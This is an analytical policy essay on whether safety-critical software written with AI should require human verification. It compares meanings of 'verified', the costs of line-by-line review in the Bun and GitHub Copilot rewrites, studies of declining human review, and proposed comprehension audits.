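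None of these regimes appears to require suppliers and assessors to tell each other which models they used. The closest existing practices each cover only one side. The FRC wants auditors to record their use of AI on the audit file, and the MHRA invites drug companies to disclose AI use in their replies to inspectors. If both sides had to record the model, its version and what it did, they could notice when they had used the same one. This would take little effort, but the disclosure could become boilerplate, and different model names wouldn't prove that the errors were independent.

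Regulators and standards also don't seem to require firms to test whether different tools make the same errors. DO-330 and the FRC's guidance both have firms test each tool separately, and Annex 22 would do the same for simpler models. A supplier's reviewing model and an assessor's model could therefore each pass and still miss mostly the same faults.

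## Should safety-critical code have to be verified by a human?

Human-verified code is code that a competent person has checked and is accountable for. A rule requiring it for safety-critical software would be easy to write but hard to apply, because "checked" could mean anything from clicking an approval button to spending months reading the code.

### Who asks for it now

No general law seems to require a person to verify all safety-critical code, although a bill somewhere may propose it. The closest duties come from technical standards and industry rules. Analog Devices' *Can AI Code Be Safe?* lists 16 properties that safety software should have under IEC 61508, including "simplicity and understandability". A supplier would struggle to claim that its code has this property if none of its engineers could follow it.

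Outside safety engineering, SOC 2 auditors expect authorised people to review and approve code changes, and the payment card industry's security standard calls for "qualified personnel" to evaluate them. tianpan.co, an engineering blog, argues that such rules rest on the assumption that whoever approved a change understood it. Suppose an AI model writes 300 lines of code and the tests for them, one developer finds the code plausible and another approves it. The log will show two human reviews, even if neither developer worked out how the code controls access to patients' data.

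Some open-source projects ask for more. The Linux kernel's guidance on coding assistants makes the person who submits AI-generated code responsible for reviewing all of it. LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, tells contributors to read such code before asking anyone else to review it, and expects them to be able to answer questions about it. Other projects are still divided. One member of the Rust Project, which develops the Rust programming language, writes that reaching a shared understanding of AI models has been difficult, partly because the best ones are expensive to use.

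Companies set their own policies too. Microsoft's .NET team says it keeps "full ownership" of the code an AI agent contributes to its software. In ten months the agent proposed 878 changes, and the team accepted 535 of them.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) makes a much more demanding proposal. Leading AI developers would have to prove to independent auditors that the people responsible for a piece of research or code understand it. If those people couldn't explain it, the company would have to pause any release that depends on it. Bodkin and colleagues designed the audits for AI laboratories but think the idea could extend to other software.

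### Four things "verified" could mean

- **Approved:** an authorised person agrees that the code can go into use. That person may have studied it closely or only seen that the tests passed.
- **Read line by line:** a person reads all the code and compares it with the requirements.
- **Explained:** the people responsible can tell an outsider what the code does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail.
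- **Covered by a checked specification:** tests or proofs cover the code, and a person has confirmed that they demand the right behaviour.

The table applies these meanings to three faults in the brake controller described earlier.

| Meaning | Timeout set to 100 ms instead of 10 | Timer that counts only once every 10 ms | Broken sensor missing from the hazard analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | Caught only by luck | Caught only by luck | Caught only by luck |
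| Read line by line | Probably caught, if the reader has the requirement | Caught if the reader knows the timer | Caught if the reader thinks of it |
| Explained | Probably caught, if the assessor asks about the limit | Caught if the assessor asks how the code measures time | Caught if the assessor asks how sensors fail |
| Covered by a checked specification | Caught, if a test or proof covers the exact limit | Caught only by tests on the real controller | Missed |

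The recent rewrite of Bun shows how much the choice matters. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. In May 2026 its creator used Anthropic's Claude to translate its 535,496 lines from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how two other instances of Claude reviewed every line. Bun's existing test suite, which makes over a million checks, in effect served as the specification. Sumner merged the result after it had passed the suite and after confirming that the tests had really run.

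The rewrite still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one, Claude used a value of 64 where the original program used 2,048, and marked it as a stand-in in a comment. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects hit the limit. The tests and the AI reviewers missed the problem, but a person reading the line would probably have asked about the comment.

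Another fault was much harder to see. The original code performed an essential step inside a safety check. Rust's nearest equivalent of that check is omitted from the version users receive, so the step was omitted too. The two lines look almost identical, so a person comparing them could easily have missed the difference. An experienced Rust programmer or a test of the finished version might have caught it.

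### What would reading everything cost?

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied programmers who reviewed their own small programs. At 200 lines an hour or slower, these reviews caught more than half of the faults. Even careful reading therefore misses many faults, and faster reading would probably miss more.

At that rate, reading 800,000 lines takes 4,000 hours. GitHub produced slightly more code than those 800,000 lines when it used AI agents to rewrite the software that runs its Copilot coding assistant, a project described in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026). According to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026), the work took about 14.5 weeks and cost roughly $120,000 in AI use. Reading all the code in the same period would have taken seven people working 40 hours a week,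 and more in practice, since few people can read code attentively all day. At $100 an hour, the reading would have cost $400,000.

Jovanović points out that Toub's colleagues reviewed the work, but no human read all of it. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests (sets of changes that developers submit for review). If these contained all the new code, they averaged over 6,000 lines each, which would take about 31 hours to read.

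The Bun rewrite is a more extreme case. It added 1,009,272 lines, which would take about 5,000 hours to read. To finish within the 11 days, Sumner would have needed 57 people reading for eight hours a day. At its peak, Claude wrote 1,300 lines a minute, which would take one person more than six hours to read.

Most safety-critical code doesn't arrive too fast for people to read. Microsoft's agent added 95,000 lines to .NET in ten months. At 200 lines an hour, reading them would take about 48 hours a month, less than a third of one engineer's time. Reading all of a 20,000-line brake controller would take 100 hours, which a company can easily afford for a product that goes into thousands of cars. A duty to read every line would therefore most burden companies with very large programs and those that want to rewrite them quickly.

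Requiring a human to verify safety-critical code would remove some of AI's speed advantage. The software developer Julien Danjou estimates that AI could have translated a Python program into Rust for his company in a few days. The project took three weeks because his team split it into changes of a few hundred lines that a person could review in one sitting.

### A company that doubled its output

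*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief wanted them to double their output with AI. The average developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI, but can't tell how much of the rest came from AI.

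The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise. But the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers covered 84% of changes by the end.

The share of reverted changes is a weak measure of safety, so it doesn't establish that the missing human reviews had added little. Developers revert a change only when someone notices a problem and undoing the change is the easiest solution. If a brake controller waits 100 milliseconds instead of 10, the error may go unnoticed until a sensor breaks.

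The share can also fall while the number of bad changes grows. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer made 1.8 times as many changes as before and 1.4 times as many reverts. This lowers the share by about a fifth, but developers still have to undo 40% more changes. The company sells customer support software, so faults in it rarely injure anyone. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, and say that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

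### The case for a human duty

One reason to require human verification is accountability. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable checked more and showed less automation bias. But the person named as verifier may serve only to take the blame, which the researcher Madeleine Elish calls being a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact. Bodkin and colleagues would therefore protect individuals from punishment and have the company bear the consequences through delayed releases.

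People may also catch faults that AI misses, as they did in the study of real code changes described earlier. This argument supports human review only where it catches additional faults. A company can measure where it does.

I think the strongest argument for human verification is that someone has to understand the software when it goes wrong. In a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin, developers who learned a new programming library with AI understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. Burns and colleagues also warn in their workshop report that less experienced engineers can become dependent on AI tools. If brakes begin to fail on the road, the supplier needs engineers who already know how the controller works.

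Reading finished code may not be enough to keep those skills. Engineers might learn more by writing some of the code themselves or practising on known faults. Some developers manage without those skills. Danjou couldn't write the Rust code that his company released. He could compare its results with those of the old Python program, but a supplier building a new kind of brake controller has no old program to compare it with.

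### The case against

Requiring reviewers to read more code could tire them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, each reviewer's load doubled, and the typical reviewer gave about twice as many approvals without comment. In open source, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when a person wrote a pull request with AI, developers usually closed it without any explicit review. The obvious remedy is to limit how much code enters the product to what its reviewers can handle. That would slow development somewhat, which seems acceptable for brake software.

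Reading code is also a poor way to find some kinds of fault. TrustInSoft's *Acceleration Does Not Replace Verification* argues that human oversight alone can't be relied on to catch subtle memory errors in thousands of lines of generated embedded code. TrustInSoft sells mathematical analysis tools, so it has an interest in saying this, but it is probably right. This is a reason to add such tools while still asking whether anyone understands the code.

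A "human-verified" label can also give an assessor false comfort, leading them to skip a test that would have found a fault. To reduce this risk, the label should state exactly what the person checked. Similarly, tianpan.co suggests recording what reviewers evaluated, such as the code's connections to other systems, instead of implying that they understood every line.

Requiring human verification could also delay safety improvements. The new version of Bun fixes 128 bugs, including one that leaked about 3 megabytes of memory every time a developer built a project. Sumner estimates that a rewrite by hand would have taken three engineers a year, and says it would never have happened in practice. Anthropic's coding tool switched to the Rust version about a month after the merge, and Willison (2026) reports that "barely anyone noticed". If a rule had required someone to read a million lines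 first, users might still have the old bugs.

Urgent fixes are usually much smaller than that. A 300-line correction takes an hour and a half to read, and a regulator could let a supplier release it in an emergency and finish the verification within a few days. Large rewrites are a real problem for a rule that requires humans to read the code. For software like Bun, a regulator could accept the old tests and human reading of a sample of the code, but it should be much more careful with brake software, where a hidden fault could kill someone before an engineer fixes it.

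The last objection is that AI may be the better reviewer. The best model in the study of real changes found nearly two thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had missed. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* says that more than 12,000 organisations run its AI reviewer on every pull request. In *Software 2.0*, Stannard describes a security-critical project whose code he does not read. The project helps another program recognise which commands are safe to run. Stannard relies on tests, including cases in which the program should have refused a command. Faults still get through, but he can analyse them quickly.

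This approach suits software whose failures developers can see and correct, which often isn't true of a brake controller. Still, a rule that made companies cut AI review to pay for human reading could make products less safe. It would be better to require both for the most dangerous code, and to drop the human reading if planted-fault tests show that it catches almost nothing that AI review misses.

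### Narrower rules

Suppose a car maker has 800,000 lines of software, of which 40,000 belong to functions at the highest integrity level. Another 10,000 lines specify what the software must do and how its parts exchange data. The table shows how long human review would take under different rules. A careful reader would probably need longer for a specification than for the same amount of code.

| What people must verify | Time at 200 lines an hour | Main weakness |
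|---|---|---|
| All code | 4,000 hours | Reviewers may stop paying attention |
| Only code at the highest integrity level | 200 hours | A rating that is too low exempts dangerous code |
| Only specifications and interfaces | 50 hours | The code may contain choices that no specification mentions |
| All code without a machine-checked proof | Depends on how much the proofs cover | The proof may cover only part of what matters |

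Limiting the rule to the highest integrity level would fit existing practice, since safety standards already call for more independence at higher levels. But the rule would depend entirely on the integrity ratings, and AI models often underrated hazards in the study described earlier, so people would have to set the ratings. Engineers would also need to show that lower-rated code can't interfere with the critical part, for example by overwriting its memory.

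A rule for specifications and interfaces would take the least work, and software can support it. On Akka.NET, another project Stannard works on, developers save a copy of the entire public interface and a test detects any change to it, so a person has to read only the difference. However, if the model adds an unspecified timeout inside the code without changing the interface, the reviewer won't see it. The supplier would need a separate search for such choices, which AI could do and a person could review.

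An exemption for machine-checked proofs makes sense if it covers only what the proof establishes. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes an effort to prove that about 34,000 functions in Rust's standard library are free of undefined behaviour, meaning errors after which a program might do anything. Such a proof would give people good reason to stop looking for those errors, but it would not show that a 10-millisecond timeout is correct. The library is also released every six weeks, so its developers have to keep updating the proofs.

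For the brake controller, a combination of these rules would probably work best. People would set the integrity ratings and check the specifications for all the software. For code at the highest level, the responsible engineers would also have to explain it to the assessor, but they would not have to search for faults that a proof had ruled out. I would not make line-by-line reading a legal duty, because that would reward engineers for finishing the code even if they didn't understand it. They might have to read most of it anyway to be able to explain it, but they would then be reading to understand it.

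### How could an inspector tell?

An approval record shows only that somebody approved the code. The time between opening and approving it is more informative. A reviewer who approves 2,000 lines after six minutes would have had to read 20,000 lines an hour, 100 times the rate above. A longer time proves less, since the reviewer may have left the file open without reading it.

Counting reviews can also hide a loss of attention. Bodkin and colleagues examined pull requests from 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. Among ordinary contributors' changes with no detectable AI use, the share reviewed by another person stayed at about 80% from early 2024 to mid-2026, but reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier level. Counting comments as well would help inspectors notice such a decline, but only until reviewers began asking AI to write them.

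Explanations are harder to fake in person. In a comprehension audit, the auditors choose a piece of work, study it and call in the people responsible at short notice. Those people have up to about 90 minutes to explain the work, and may use AI to find and display it but not to answer questions. For the brake controller, an inspector could ask what happens if a sensor sends nothing for 11 milliseconds, where the code decides this and why the limit is 10. Different engineers can answer different questions, but someone must be able to answer on every important point.

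The short notice makes cramming difficult. Auditors also look for records made at the time of the decision, so engineers can't pass just by studying the night before. If the engineer who understood an important system has left, Bodkin and colleagues suggest giving the successors about two months to learn it.

Auditing a random sample of contributions can detect a widespread problem, as repeating a supplier's tests can. If a quarter of all contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, 90 audits are needed for the same chance. Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits in practice, and Bodkin and colleagues say their grading criteria still need work.

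If a supplier relies on tests and a checked and signed specification, the inspector can find out whether the tests cover what the specification requires. The inspector changes the timeout from 10 milliseconds to 11 in a copy of the controller's code and runs the tests again. If they all still pass, they don't check the 10-millisecond limit, even if the specification requires it.
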